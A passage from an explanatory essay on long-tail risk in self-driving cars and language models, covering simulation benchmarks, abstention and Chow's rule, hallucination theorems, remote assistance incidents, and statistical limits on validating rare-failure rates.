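Part of the gain came from rejecting bad plans. Averaged over ordinary and changed routes, SparseDriveV2 succeeded 63% of the time alone, 74% with the checker and better detection of nearby objects, and 83% once the language model could also choose maneuvers. Choosing maneuvers at random gave 73%, so the model's judgment mattered, not just the extra options. Collisions fell from 0.445 per route to 0.050 with the checker and better detection, but rose to 0.145 when the system tried to get past obstacles instead of stopping.

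This is the best evidence in these tests that general reasoning helps a car in a strange situation. But the language model can only pick from the maneuvers that people put in the library, and in tight spaces the car often stopped because none of them fitted. Each decision also takes seconds, which is acceptable behind a parked truck but too slow when a child runs into the road.

### Work zones from dashcam videos

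People invented the strange situations in Fail2Drive, so the test shares some of the weakness of simulated training events. In *Dash2Sim*, Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues (2026) instead built a dataset of simulated scenes, ROADWork4D, from dashcam videos of real work zones, which have also troubled commercial robotaxis. To check each scene, they replayed the human driver's path through it and kept the scene if the path scored above 90 out of 100. This left 2,201 scenes from 17 US cities.

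They then tested planners that had trained on ordinary driving and that received a map and the positions of all the objects. Three learned planners scored between 18 and 33, a rule-based planner scored 53, and a hybrid of learning and rules scored 57.5. Removing all moving traffic raised the hybrid's score only to 62, so most of the difficulty came from the layout of the work zone. Cones and barriers often direct cars out of their usual lane, and the planners tended to stay in it.

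The scoring is somewhat harsh, because it treats only the lanes near the human driver's route as drivable. Counting any mapped lane as drivable raised the hybrid's score to 69 and the learned planners' scores to between 23 and 43. In this test, rules written by people transferred better to work zones than behavior learned from ordinary traffic. But none of these planners reasons in language, so the test doesn't show how a model like Alpamayo would do.

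### How people cope

The natural reply to these failures is that people usually cope with new situations, without a billion miles of practice or a list of everything that might happen. If people can handle kinds of situations they haven't seen before, such situations must be manageable in principle.

Koopman's encounter with the dog on its hind legs suggests how a driver can handle something new. He had not seen this while driving before, but he knew a lot about dogs. People bring a lifetime of other experience to the road, and developers are trying to supply a substitute by building on models trained on text, pictures and video from outside driving. Koopman also slowed down before he understood what was going on, which works in many strange situations. The models in Fail2Drive mostly did not do this, and tended to keep following the lane when they encountered something unfamiliar.

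How often people fail in new situations is harder to establish. The human drivers in ROADWork4D got through every work zone, but the source videos contained no at-fault incidents, and the researchers discarded scenes in which the human path scored badly. None of the three tests measured how often a sample of people made mistakes in the same strange situations. A robotaxi company would need to know whether "usually" means nine times in ten or 9,999 times in 10,000.

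### Transfer or better coverage

In these tests, systems most clearly handle new things that closely resemble familiar ones. A car that brakes for pedestrians will often brake for a deer, and one that stops at clean stop signs will usually stop at a dirty one. But when the right response was unfamiliar, such as waiting at a completely blocked road, the strongest models' scores fell by about half.

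The benefit of better coverage is easier to demonstrate. Gerstenecker and colleagues extended a rule-based driver to handle their new scenarios and gave it full information from the simulator, and it succeeded on 95% of the changed routes. Ghosh and colleagues found that training one of the weaker planners on work zones from a single city improved its score across all 17 cities, and that training on ten cities gave most of the benefit. Even after training on all 17, the planner only matched another learned planner that had never trained on work zones.

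The supervisor in *AUTOAGENTO* falls somewhere between transfer and coverage. Its developers trained extra detectors for pedestrians and stationary obstacles, two of the things the driving models had been hitting. Nobody outside Anthropic knows everything Claude Opus 5 learned from. Fail2Drive's rules allow this kind of general training, and a road painted on a wall is an old cartoon joke, so it may not have been new to a language model. Whether the car coped through transfer or coverage makes no difference to the passenger, but it matters a great deal for predicting how the car will handle the next surprise.

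With the supervisor, BridgeDrive still failed on about 15% of the changed routes, three times its failure rate on the ordinary ones. By the identity, new kinds of situation contribute about a seventh of M to the residual error if a system fails on 15% of them, which is a little under one nine better than if it failed on all of them. This rate can't be compared directly with Koopman's target of one critical mishap per 100 million miles, because a failed route in a simulator is usually much less serious. But at a failure rate near 15%, most of the nines would still have to come from making new kinds of situation rare or making failures on them harmless.

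## The view that unfamiliar cases can be caught instead of solved

A driverless car can get past a strange scene without hurting anyone even if it doesn't understand the scene. If it can detect that the scene is strange, it can stop or ask a person what to do. Similarly, a chatbot can say that it doesn't know. Engineers call this abstention, which means declining to answer or act alone when confidence is too low.

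Abstention prevents failures by reducing the number of attempts. It doesn't lower the missing mass, M, or make a system any better at handling new kinds of situation. In the earlier example of a fleet with an M of 12%, the cars failed on 30% of events of a new kind and 1% of familiar ones, for a residual error of about 4.5%. If the cars recognized nine out of ten events of a new kind and handed them over safely, the residual error would fall to about 1.2%. To get the same result from experience alone, the fleet would have to bring M down to about 0.8%. With abstention, though, the cars would need help with nearly 11% of the unusual events they meet.

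### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow, who studied machines for reading printed characters, worked out when such a machine should refuse to guess. Under Chow's rule, a system abstains when the expected cost of an error exceeds the cost of abstaining. If its answer has a probability c of being right, it should abstain when

(1 − c) × (cost of an error) > cost of abstaining

Suppose a machine reads the addresses on 1,000 letters. A letter that goes to the wrong town costs $10, and a clerk who never makes a mistake charges $1 to read an address, so the machine should give the clerk any letter it has more than a 10% chance of misreading. The machine reads 800 clean letters with 99.5% accuracy, 100 smudged ones with 80% and 100 very bad ones with 30%. Coverage is the share of letters that the machine handles itself.

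| Letters the machine reads | Coverage | Letters misread | Error rate on letters it reads | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 100% | 94 | 9.4% | $940 |
| Clean and smudged | 90% | 24 | 2.7% | $340 |
| Clean only | 80% | 4 | 0.5% | $240 |
| None | 0% | 0 | – | $1,000 |

Chow's rule selects the third row, which has the lowest cost of the four. But the right coverage depends heavily on how much an error costs. If a misread address cost $1,000, the machine should decline any letter with more than a one in a thousand chance of error. Every letter here exceeds that threshold, so the machine would be useless even though it reads most letters almost perfectly.

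The rule also needs the machine to supply an accurate value for c. Suppose the 100 very bad letters are in a script new to the machine, and it reports 99.5% confidence on those too. It keeps them and misreads 70, so the total cost is $840 instead of $240. An inspector would notice this, because the machine would be wrong on about 8% of the letters it reported high confidence on. But if the new script appeared on only one letter in a thousand, the machine's average confidence would almost exactly match its accuracy, and it would still misread most of the letters in that script.

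### Why imitating text means inventing facts

Theorists can say more about abstention for language models than for cars, because they can prove that a model that faithfully imitates its training text must make things up. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) consider arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from other facts, such as that a woman had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. A hallucination here is a plausible but false statement of this type.

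A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala apply the same idea to statements. All the statements that a calibrated model produces with a given probability together make up the same share of its output as of real text.

If 20% of the facts in future text are missing from the training data, a calibrated model has to give about 20% of its output to statements that aren't in that data either. Otherwise it would state the facts in its training data more often than real text does. The model can't distinguish the true new statements from the false ones, and the false ones far outnumber the true (there are many lunches that the woman didn't have), so nearly all of that 20% is false.

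The share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data is the Good–Turing estimate of that 20%. Kalai and Vempala prove that, for at least 99% of training sets,

hallucination rate ≥ singleton share − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts / number of possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

where n is the number of training documents. The last two terms are tiny for a large body of text and facts with many plausible alternatives. If half of the posts about people's lunches describe something that no other post mentions, a calibrated model will invent about half of the lunches it reports.

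The proof needs some assumptions about the unseen statements. They must all be about equally likely to be true, and none can be far more common than the rest. *Innovation: An Almost Characterization of Hallucination*, a follow-up paper, points out that without the assumption about how common they are, the bound becomes empty once the training data are large enough relative to the number of unseen statements. (*Innovation* (2026) also offers new lower bounds to complement the originals.)

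The bound doesn't apply to arithmetic, where a model can learn the rule, or to facts that appear many times. Authors advertise their papers, so most titles appear on several web pages. Kalai and Vempala therefore see no statistical reason for a model to invent references, but models have often invented them anyway. One possible cause is that a model has limited room to store titles along with everything else. If so, looking titles up in a database should help.

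Kalai and Vempala titled their paper "Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate", but they warn readers not to conclude that hallucination is inevitable. Their theorem covers models that have only been through pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then train the model further, which can reduce hallucination but make the model less well calibrated.

### Saying "I don't know"

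Kalai, now at OpenAI, returned to the problem with Nachum and two other co-authors in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). They asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open-source model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, as his birthday is in the autumn.

Their new theorem covers questions and allows "I don't know" as a valid answer. Let s be the share of training examples whose question gets an answer only that once, W the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, N the number of training examples and δ the miscalibration. With at least 99% probability,

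error rate ≥ s − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

A birthday question has 364 possible wrong answers. If 20% of the examples are singletons and there are 100 million examples, a perfectly calibrated model gets at least 18% of birthday questions wrong. Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated learner whose error rate would be at most about 20.1% in this case, so the lower bound is nearly tight. With a million examples, the lower bound is much looser, at 7.7%.

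The proof compares answering a question with the easier task of judging whether a given answer is valid. The judge sees valid answers mixed with an equal number of random wrong ones. The language model serves as the judge, accepting any answer to which it assigns a probability above a certain threshold. Kalai and colleagues show that the model's error rate when it writes its own answers is at least about twice its error rate as a judge, minus small corrections. For a birthday that the training data never mention, the judge can only guess and is wrong about half the time. A calibrated model that has to name a date will therefore be wrong almost every time.

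They also explain why pretraining produces calibrated models. If a model gave too much total probability to the answers above the threshold, scaling those probabilities down would improve its score on the training objective, so training tends to remove the excess.

A developer can still build a system that never hallucinates. Kalai and colleagues describe one that uses a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and says "I don't know" to everything else. The theorem doesn't apply to this system because it doesn't imitate text. For example, it declines to answer most questions about birthdays, whereas people who write about birthdays usually state them. M is as high as before because the system has no facts beyond those in its database, but it now says "I don't know" where it would otherwise have given a wrong answer.

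Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep hallucinating partly because of how they are graded. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so guessing can only help. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined graded this way. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit for admitting ignorance, though possibly less than for a fair answer containing a hallucination.

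Their remedy is to tell the model, in each question, to answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. The expected score from answering is then

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when c is greater than t. This is Chow's rule, with the costs written into the marks. A wrong answer loses 1 point if t is 50%, 3 points if t is 75% and 9 points if t is 90%. (The paper gives the middle penalty as 2, apparently a slip.)

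Suppose two models each answer the same 70 of 100 questions correctly. One leaves the other 30 blank, and the second guesses and gets three of them right. Under ordinary grading, the second model scores higher, 73 to 70. With t at 75%, each wrong answer loses three points, so the second model loses 81 points for its 27 wrong answers and ends at −8, while the first still has 70.

Other researchers had already proposed penalties for wrong answers, usually in separate tests of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to adopt them, because developers compete on those benchmarks, and want the instructions to state the threshold. A model could then do well at every threshold by adjusting how often it answers. If the threshold is hidden, developers have to guess how cautious the model should be. Ideally the penalty would match the harm an error causes, but they consider that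 impractical because the harm varies between users.

The survey of benchmarks shows that developers have an incentive to build models that guess, but not how much less models would hallucinate without that incentive. Better grading also can't give a model an accurate value for c, and further training may make that value less accurate. Both papers reproduce OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on a multiple-choice test, where the model was well calibrated after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards preferred answers.

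Some evidence supports optimism about c. Kalai and Vempala cite several studies that found signs of a hallucination in the model's probabilities or internal activity, or by asking it further questions. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays, which was a fairly strong hint that it didn't know the answer. A model can also give a vaguer answer, such as "sometime in autumn", which would have been correct here and more useful than no answer.

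### Limits, safe stops and remote helpers

A driverless car first abstains by avoiding some places and conditions altogether. Its operational design domain is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which it may operate. Waymo classifies its system as Level 4 on the industry's scale of automation. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, explains that a Level 4 system drives without human intervention only within its operational design domain and should be able to stop safely by itself if something fails.

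A company can use the operational design domain, the set of conditions a car is designed to drive in, to rule out snow or freeways, but not a dog on its hind legs. The car also has to detect when it has left the domain, and a rule against driving into smoke doesn't help a car that can't recognize smoke. In July 2026, Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, recalled over a hundred vehicles because they failed to identify smoke, after one drove into an active emergency, according to Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride*.

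When a car has trouble during a trip, it can enter what the industry calls a minimal risk condition, which usually means it has pulled over to the side of the road. Under guidance from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry body, a car that meets circumstances it wasn't designed for can also request remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere advises the car without directly controlling it (AVSC, 2023).

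Waymo's remote agents answer questions that its cars send, such as whether a passenger has left a mess or how to get around an obstacle, rather than watching the cars. Each question goes to the first free agent with the right training, and the reply takes seconds on average. The car keeps driving itself in the meantime and can reject the advice. Tesla goes further by letting its staff drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour. Waymo's agents can prompt a stopped car to creep onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but by February 2026 they had done this only in training.

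If nobody answers, the car should still be safe. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, told Senator Edward Markey that its truck would then make a safe maneuver, such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo gave him a similar assurance about cars that lose the connection.

### How often the cars ask

The number of remote assistance requests per mile would show how much self-driving cars depend on people. Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies for this number in February 2026, and all seven refused to disclose it, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems*, an essay in Koopman's newsletter, describes remote assistance sessions as "frequent".

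Waymo's published staffing figures don't show how often its cars request help. According to the company's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars that drove over four million miles and gave over 400,000 rides a week. That is one agent for every 43 cars. Over a week, 70 agents provide 11,760 hours of work, or about 1 minute 46 seconds per ride. If each request took 20 seconds of an agent's time, agents who were never idle could answer at most about five requests per ride. The figures are also consistent with agents being idle most of the time and answering one request every few rides.

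Waymo argued in its letter to Markey that the raw number of requests is a poor measure of how well its cars drive. It said that cars also send requests when they could confidently proceed, and that in a "vast majority" of cases the car resolves the issue itself before an agent replies. Waymo added that requests per mile had fallen materially. These are reasonable objections to a single total, and they are also a good argument for breaking the total down by type of request. That would separate long-tail problems, such as how to pass a burning truck, from unrelated ones, such as litter on the back seat.

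### Koopman's four conditions

In Koopman's view, remote assistance is safe only if the car requests help when it needs it, the helper understands the scene and has enough time and control to act, and someone or something limits the damage from the helper's mistakes.

He considers the first of these far from solved, because machine learning tends to be overconfident on edge cases. A car trained on dry roads and wet ones may treat a damp road as completely dry or completely wet, without detecting that it is neither. Koopman's team once found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training included no rain or construction zones. A car that doesn't detect a person won't request help with one. Nor would SimLingo have requested help in the Fail2Drive tests when it planned a path along a picture of a road on a wall.

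The worst known case involved Cruise, then a rival of Waymo. In San Francisco in 2023, one of its robotaxis hit a pedestrian, who was trapped underneath. Koopman's *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles* reports that the car sent a crash alert to its remote center but misdiagnosed the crash and began to pull over without waiting for a reply, dragging the woman along the road. Koopman's *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers* notes that the maneuver was meant to make the scene safer. Pulling over is sensible after most crashes, but it was wrong here because the woman was under the car.

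A helper who joins late may not know what has happened. Koopman asks whether a person lying on the ground was struck or just tripped, and whether the car passed a "road closed" sign a quarter of a mile back. If the live video doesn't show this, the helper might have to review earlier footage. Koopman estimates that understanding a complex scene can take tens of seconds or longer. At 35 miles per hour, a car travels about 500 feet in ten seconds.

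Markey's office concentrates on a smaller delay, the time a signal takes to travel between car and helper. Waymo's median is 150 milliseconds for centers in the United States and 250 for those abroad, and other companies reported averages of up to 300. Research suggests that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but nobody has established a limit for remote advice. A tenth of a second hardly matters when the car is stopped, and even the fastest helper is too slow when it is about to hit someone. Waymo says that its agents aren't there to prevent collisions. After a Waymo car hit a student pedestrian in Santa Monica at 17 miles per hour, the agent called 911 and later directed the car to the curb, according to the NTSB.

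A staff large enough to handle strange events scattered across the country can also be too small when a single event affects a whole city and many cars need help at once. Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars froze and blocked traffic during a power failure in San Francisco in December 2025. If 1,000 cars each needed two minutes of an agent's attention, 70 agents would take nearly half an hour to help them all, even if all 70 had the right training.

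The fourth condition failed in Austin on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was loading children with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Nobody was hurt. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally, four of them before the agent replied.

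Every company told Markey that its cars would ignore dangerous advice. This is plausible when the car can detect the danger itself, such as a cyclist in the path a helper has suggested. It is much less plausible when the helper is answering a question the car couldn't resolve. Koopman makes the same point about a car that needs help telling whether a traffic light is red. If the helper gets it wrong, the car has no better information to overrule the answer with.

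Markey's office wonders whether the agent in the Austin case lacked a US driver's license or saw an outdated picture. A missing license seems unlikely, because the Waymo agents the office criticizes for not having US licenses work in the Philippines. A simpler remedy would be to have the car stay put unless two people agree that it may pass, though this would require more staff and longer waits.

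### When stopping is the danger

A chatbot can usually decline to answer without leaving the user worse off, but a car in traffic has no such neutral option. Engadget reports that a system malfunction in Wuhan, China, left at least 100 robotaxis stopped in the middle of the road. It also cites a TechCrunch investigation, based on federal workplace-injury data, which found that Waymo's and Zoox's cars caused dozens of injuries to test drivers in 2025. The most common cause was sudden braking, often for debris that wasn't there.

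If a car stops whenever it detects something unfamiliar, most of its stops will be unnecessary, because unfamiliar scenes are rare. Suppose it meets one every 10,000 miles and always recognizes it, but also raises a false alarm every 1,000 miles. Ten of every eleven alarms would be false. A fleet driving four million miles a week would make 400 useful stops and 4,000 needless ones, each with some risk of a rear-end collision. Raising the alarm threshold reduces the needless stops, but the car then misses some unfamiliar scenes.

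Pulling over also takes some skill. Markey's office notes that the companies' safe stop depends on the car reaching the side of the road without help, and a car that can't interpret a blocked tunnel may not manage that. Slowing down is often a better first response than stopping, because it gives the car and its helper more time without leaving the car stationary in traffic.

Even when abstention works perfectly, the company needs enough people to answer the questions. If the frequency of the i-th most common kind of situation is proportional to 1/i², a fleet with ten times the total experience has about a third of the missing mass. If it also drives ten times as far each week, it still meets about three times as many new kinds of situation a week and needs roughly three times as many helpers. With the heavier tail of 1/i^1.25, it needs about six times as many.

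## Can the remaining risk be measured before it appears?

Most estimates of how fast failures die away depend on the shape of the tail, which nobody knows when a system goes into use. Before release, a company has to judge the remaining risk from its own tests. The simplest evidence is a long run without failures. If a car causes λ deaths per mile on average, and the deaths occur independently, it completes m miles without one with probability e^(−λm). Setting this to 5% and solving for m gives

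m = −ln(0.05)/λ ≈ 3/λ

Cars with a death rate of λ or higher would have at most a 5% chance of driving this far without a death. A company whose cars do can therefore claim with 95% confidence that their death rate is below λ.

Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016) applied this method to American roads, which had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 2.996 by 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ gives about 275 million miles. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death during the test would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

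A safe car can easily fail this test. One twice as safe as human drivers has only a 22% chance of completing 275 million miles without a death, and one ten times as safe has a 74% chance. Estimating the death rate to within 20% takes even longer, because a company would have to observe (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so about four million miles without one would show that a car matches the human injury rate.

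Fleets have grown a great deal since 2016. At the four million miles a week that Waymo reported in early 2026, driving 275 million miles takes about 16 months. But those miles are driven with passengers in the cars and pedestrians around them, so people are exposed to the risk while it is being measured. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) warned that it might be impossible to gauge safety accurately until very many driverless cars were on the road.

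Counting miles has the great advantage of covering failures nobody has imagined, because an unforeseen kind of crash is counted like any other. But the calculation assumes that neither the car nor its surroundings change. The reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini stated the same assumption when he defended the RAND calculation in a mailing-list discussion in December 2025.

### What a clean record predicts

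Strigini had worked on this problem for decades. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what someone with no prior opinion should expect after t₀ hours without a failure. Using Bayes' rule, they found that the probability of going another t hours without one is

t₀/(t₀ + t)

After a run of any length without a failure, the chance of another equally long one is therefore 50%. By the same formula, a fleet that has driven 275 million miles without a death has a 78% chance of at least one death in its next billion miles.

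Someone who already believes the system is very safe will get a more reassuring answer, but mostly because of that belief. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer who wants to conclude from only a thousand hours of testing that the median time to the next failure is a million hours has to start out with nearly that belief.

Littlewood and Strigini wrote about systems such as airliners, for which engineers often quote a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even at that rate, a thousand aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of such a failure. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Engineers would have to test one copy for an average of 1.1 million years to see it fail, or 10,000 copies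 for an average of 114 years to see the first failure.

Extrapolating from earlier repairs doesn't avoid this problem. Butler and Finelli of NASA used data from an experiment in which testers removed bugs from six programs one at a time. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over the first six bugs. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aviation requirement once testers had removed 23 bugs, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

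Driving is a much easier case. At 25 miles per hour, human driving causes about one death per 3.7 million hours, roughly 270 times the aviation limit. A large fleet can accumulate enough hours to test cars against the human rate, but not against the aviation limit. A fleet that drives four million miles a week accumulates about 160,000 hours, so it would take about 120 years to reach a billion.

Even at modest levels of reliability, later improvements take longer. Littlewood and Strigini give these figures for a military-style command and control system, with times in units of running time:

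| Failures so far | Total testing time | Estimated mean time to next failure | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 | 22 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 438 | 37 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 | 54 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 | 70 |

Testing time rose almost twelvefold between the first row and the last, but the time between failures rose less than fourfold, roughly as the square root of testing time. Hutter's learner improves at the same rate when the frequency of the i-th kind is proportional to 1/i². One program can't establish a general rule, but Littlewood and Strigini report consistently seeing diminishing returns in their work.

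Their estimates assume that every repair works. A clean record before a repair can't rule out that the repair introduced a serious new fault, and they know of no way to gain confidence in the repair except to run the system for a long time afterward.

### Track records and backup systems

A company could also cite its past software releases as evidence that the next one will be safe. If its last n releases were all safe, and we had no other information, the probability that the next one is safe would be (n + 1)/(n + 2). Littlewood and Strigini use this formula for development methods in general. After 50 safe releases, the probability is 51/52, so the chance of an unsafe release is about 2%. For a company that updates its cars weekly, that would mean about one unsafe release a year. The estimate also depends on the new release being similar to the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini know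 of no convincing way to measure similarity between pieces of software.

Backup systems seem more promising. Suppose a car has two separate systems for detecting obstacles, and each misses one obstacle in 10,000. If the misses are independent, both systems miss the same obstacle only once in 100 million, and engineers can calculate this rate from fairly short tests of each system.

But the misses may not be independent. Suppose one obstacle in 10,000 is so strange that both systems always miss it, and they detect all the others. Each system still misses one in 10,000, but both miss the same one, so the backup adds nothing. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Littlewood and Strigini point out that this can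 happen even when the versions are developed completely separately, because some inputs are harder than others.

A long tail makes shared failures likely, since a scene that is rare in one system's training data will often be rare in another's. Backups can still help, but engineers have to measure how often a system and its backup fail together. For a very reliable pair, this takes as long as testing the whole car.

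### No estimate works for every tail

The Good–Turing method estimates the missing mass, which is the probability that the next case is of a kind not yet seen. It uses more of the data than a count of failures does, but when the missing mass is very small, the estimate's typical error can be much larger than the missing mass itself. For rare failures, we need an estimate whose error is small relative to the true value.

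Mossel and Ohannessian (2015), in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, prove that no method can guarantee a small relative error for every distribution when estimating the missing mass, the total probability of outcomes not yet seen. For any method, there is a distribution on which its relative error exceeds some fixed level, with at least some fixed probability, at infinitely many sample sizes.

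The proof uses a list of kinds arranged mostly in pairs. Each pair is half as common as the one before it. Within each pair, one kind is three times as common as the other, but the observer doesn't know which. A log might contain every kind up to a certain point, then only one member of the next pair, and nothing rarer. If that pair has total probability q, the rarer pairs also add up to q, and the missing member has probability q/4 or 3q/4. The missing mass is therefore either 1.25q or 1.75q.

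The log looks the same in both cases, so any method must give the same answer for both. The best single answer is about 1.46q, which is off by about 17% in either case. An opponent who chooses which member of each pair is more common can make any given method err repeatedly as the log grows.

This rules out a universal guarantee, but it doesn't make every estimate bad. Mossel and Ohannessian show only that logs like this occur with probability at least two in 10,000, though they did not seriously try to prove a higher figure.

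A heavy tail of kinds makes surprises more common, but it also makes their total probability easier to estimate. If the tail is light, with each kind half as common as the one before, even an enormous log contains only about 1.4 singletons (kinds seen exactly once) on average. About 19% of the time it contains none, and the Good–Turing estimate is then zero. Singletons keep accumulating when the tail is heavier, with the frequency of the i-th most common kind proportional to 1/i². After a million cases there are about 690, and the estimate is typically within about 5% of the truth.

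Assuming a regular tail therefore makes the remaining risk much easier to estimate. An engineer who trusts that the frequencies follow a power law can estimate the missing mass accurately and predict how fast more driving will reduce it. Light tails also become manageable if the engineer knows their general form. Mossel and Ohannessian prove that when each kind of situation is a fixed fraction as common as the one before, estimating that fraction from the data is enough to estimate the missing mass.

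Engineers can't use the log to confirm that the pattern continues among kinds too rare to have appeared. An engineer who knows that a method eventually works still doesn't know how much data is enough, because the amount needed can vary without limit from one distribution to another. Mossel and Ohannessian prove a similar result for the probability that the next observation will exceed the largest one so far. Their result also applies to heavy-tailed harm, such as the chance that the next crash will be worse than any before it.

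### Residual risk in software testing

Marcel Böhme and colleagues have used the Good–Turing estimate to gauge how much risk remains after software testing. It suits fuzzing, in which a tool runs a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Suppose a fuzzer has tried 100 million inputs and triggered 20 different faults, eight of them only once. If engineers then repair all 20 perfectly, the chance that another such input triggers a new fault is about eight in 100 million. The formula for failure-free testing doesn't apply because the test produced failures. As with a fleet's log of surprises, the estimate works only if engineers count repeats before they repair anything.

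If the fuzzer found no faults in those 100 million inputs, the formula for failure-free testing limits the rate of faults, on new or familiar paths, to three in 100 million. Testers can also count the paths that inputs took through the code. If 50 paths appeared exactly once, the chance that the next input takes a new path is about 50 in 100 million. A fault that lies only on new paths can't appear more often than that, which is a looser limit. In this case, the path count is more useful for deciding whether further testing would still reach new behavior.

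The Good–Turing estimate accounts for faults nobody has imagined, but it measures how often the fuzzer's inputs would trigger them, and real users may send very different inputs. Many fuzzers also favor variations on inputs that recently produced something new, which violates the estimate's assumption that tests are independent draws.

### Testing dangerous cases more often

Random tests are inefficient because nearly all of them are uneventful, a problem Liu and Feng call the "curse of rarity". Engineers can instead test dangerous situations much more often than they occur, then correct the results for the difference in frequency. Feng and co-authors applied this method, called accelerated testing, to driving in a 2023 paper in *Nature*.

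DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* describes one way to do this, based on a 2026 paper by Dietrich and colleagues. (DNV certifies ships and other industrial systems.) First, a statistical model looks for the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions, choosing each new test where the result should be most informative. Engineers then draw a share α of the tests from the dangerous region and the rest from normal operation. Finally, they weight each result by

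weight = (probability in normal operation)/(probability in the test)

This method, known as importance sampling, can save an enormous number of tests. Suppose that one scene in a million involves dangerous braking and that a car crashes in a tenth of those scenes, for a crash rate of one in ten million. Testers drawing scenes at random would need about 960 million to see 96 crashes. If they drew half their scenes from the dangerous group, 2,000 tests would include about 1,000 dangerous scenes and 100 crashes. Each crash would have a weight of about two in a million, which gives

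(100 × 0.000002)/2,000 = 0.0000001

This is the correct rate, with about 480,000 times fewer tests.

But almost all of the speed-up depends on knowing in advance which scenes cause crashes. Suppose the car also crashes into walls with roads painted on them, that it meets one such wall in every ten million scenes, and that nobody thought to include them. The true crash rate is then twice the estimate, and the 1,000 ordinary tests have only about a one in 10,000 chance of including such a wall. Unless we assume that all the failures lie in the dangerous region, those tests can show with 95% confidence only that the crash rate outside it is below about 0.3% of scenes.

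Dietrich and colleagues tested the method on simulations of a car following another car and a drone holding its height. DNV reports lower variance and tighter bounds than with random testing in both cases, but doesn't give an overall speed-up factor. It also lists the method's assumptions, including that the simulator resembles the real system and that engineers have described normal operation correctly.

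Another approach is to calculate an accident rate from its parts. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) models a car that moves at random between eight states. The states are defined by whether the car is driving fast or slow, whether it is at an intersection or on an open stretch of road, and whether there is a hazard that requires braking. The car may detect a hazard in time, detect it late or miss it, and some missed hazards clear up by themselves. Engineers can estimate most of these parts from ordinary driving data and tests of the car's perception system, without waiting for accidents.

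Suppose a car meets ten hazards an hour, misses one in 1,000 and crashes after one in 1,000 of those misses. It then has one accident per 100,000 hours, the rate Popov and colleagues give for an average human driver in Germany. Each of the three figures is much easier to measure than the accident rate. But the share of misses that end in a crash must be measured on hazards the car really misses, and those hazards may be unusually difficult.

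Some parts can be rare too. The data contained only two cases in which a car moving fast through an intersection went directly from not braking to braking, a transition into one of the two states where the model allows serious accidents. The model also leaves out any hazard that requires steering instead of braking. Its predicted accident rate misses any hazard its designers left out, while a count of accidents over miles driven could include it.

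### Forecasting rare behavior in language models

Language models offer evidence that road tests don't, because a developer can send a model the same query many times and measure how often it gives a bad answer, even if the first answer was harmless. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this frequency the query's elicitation probability. Most of the team worked at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models they tested.

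A developer might test 1,000 queries before release and then receive millions. The worst query among the millions will probably be worse than any of the 1,000, and Jones and colleagues try to predict by how much. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

which rises with p. Extreme-value theory, the study of the largest values in a sample, suggests that for many distributions the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly in a straight line once the score is high enough. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

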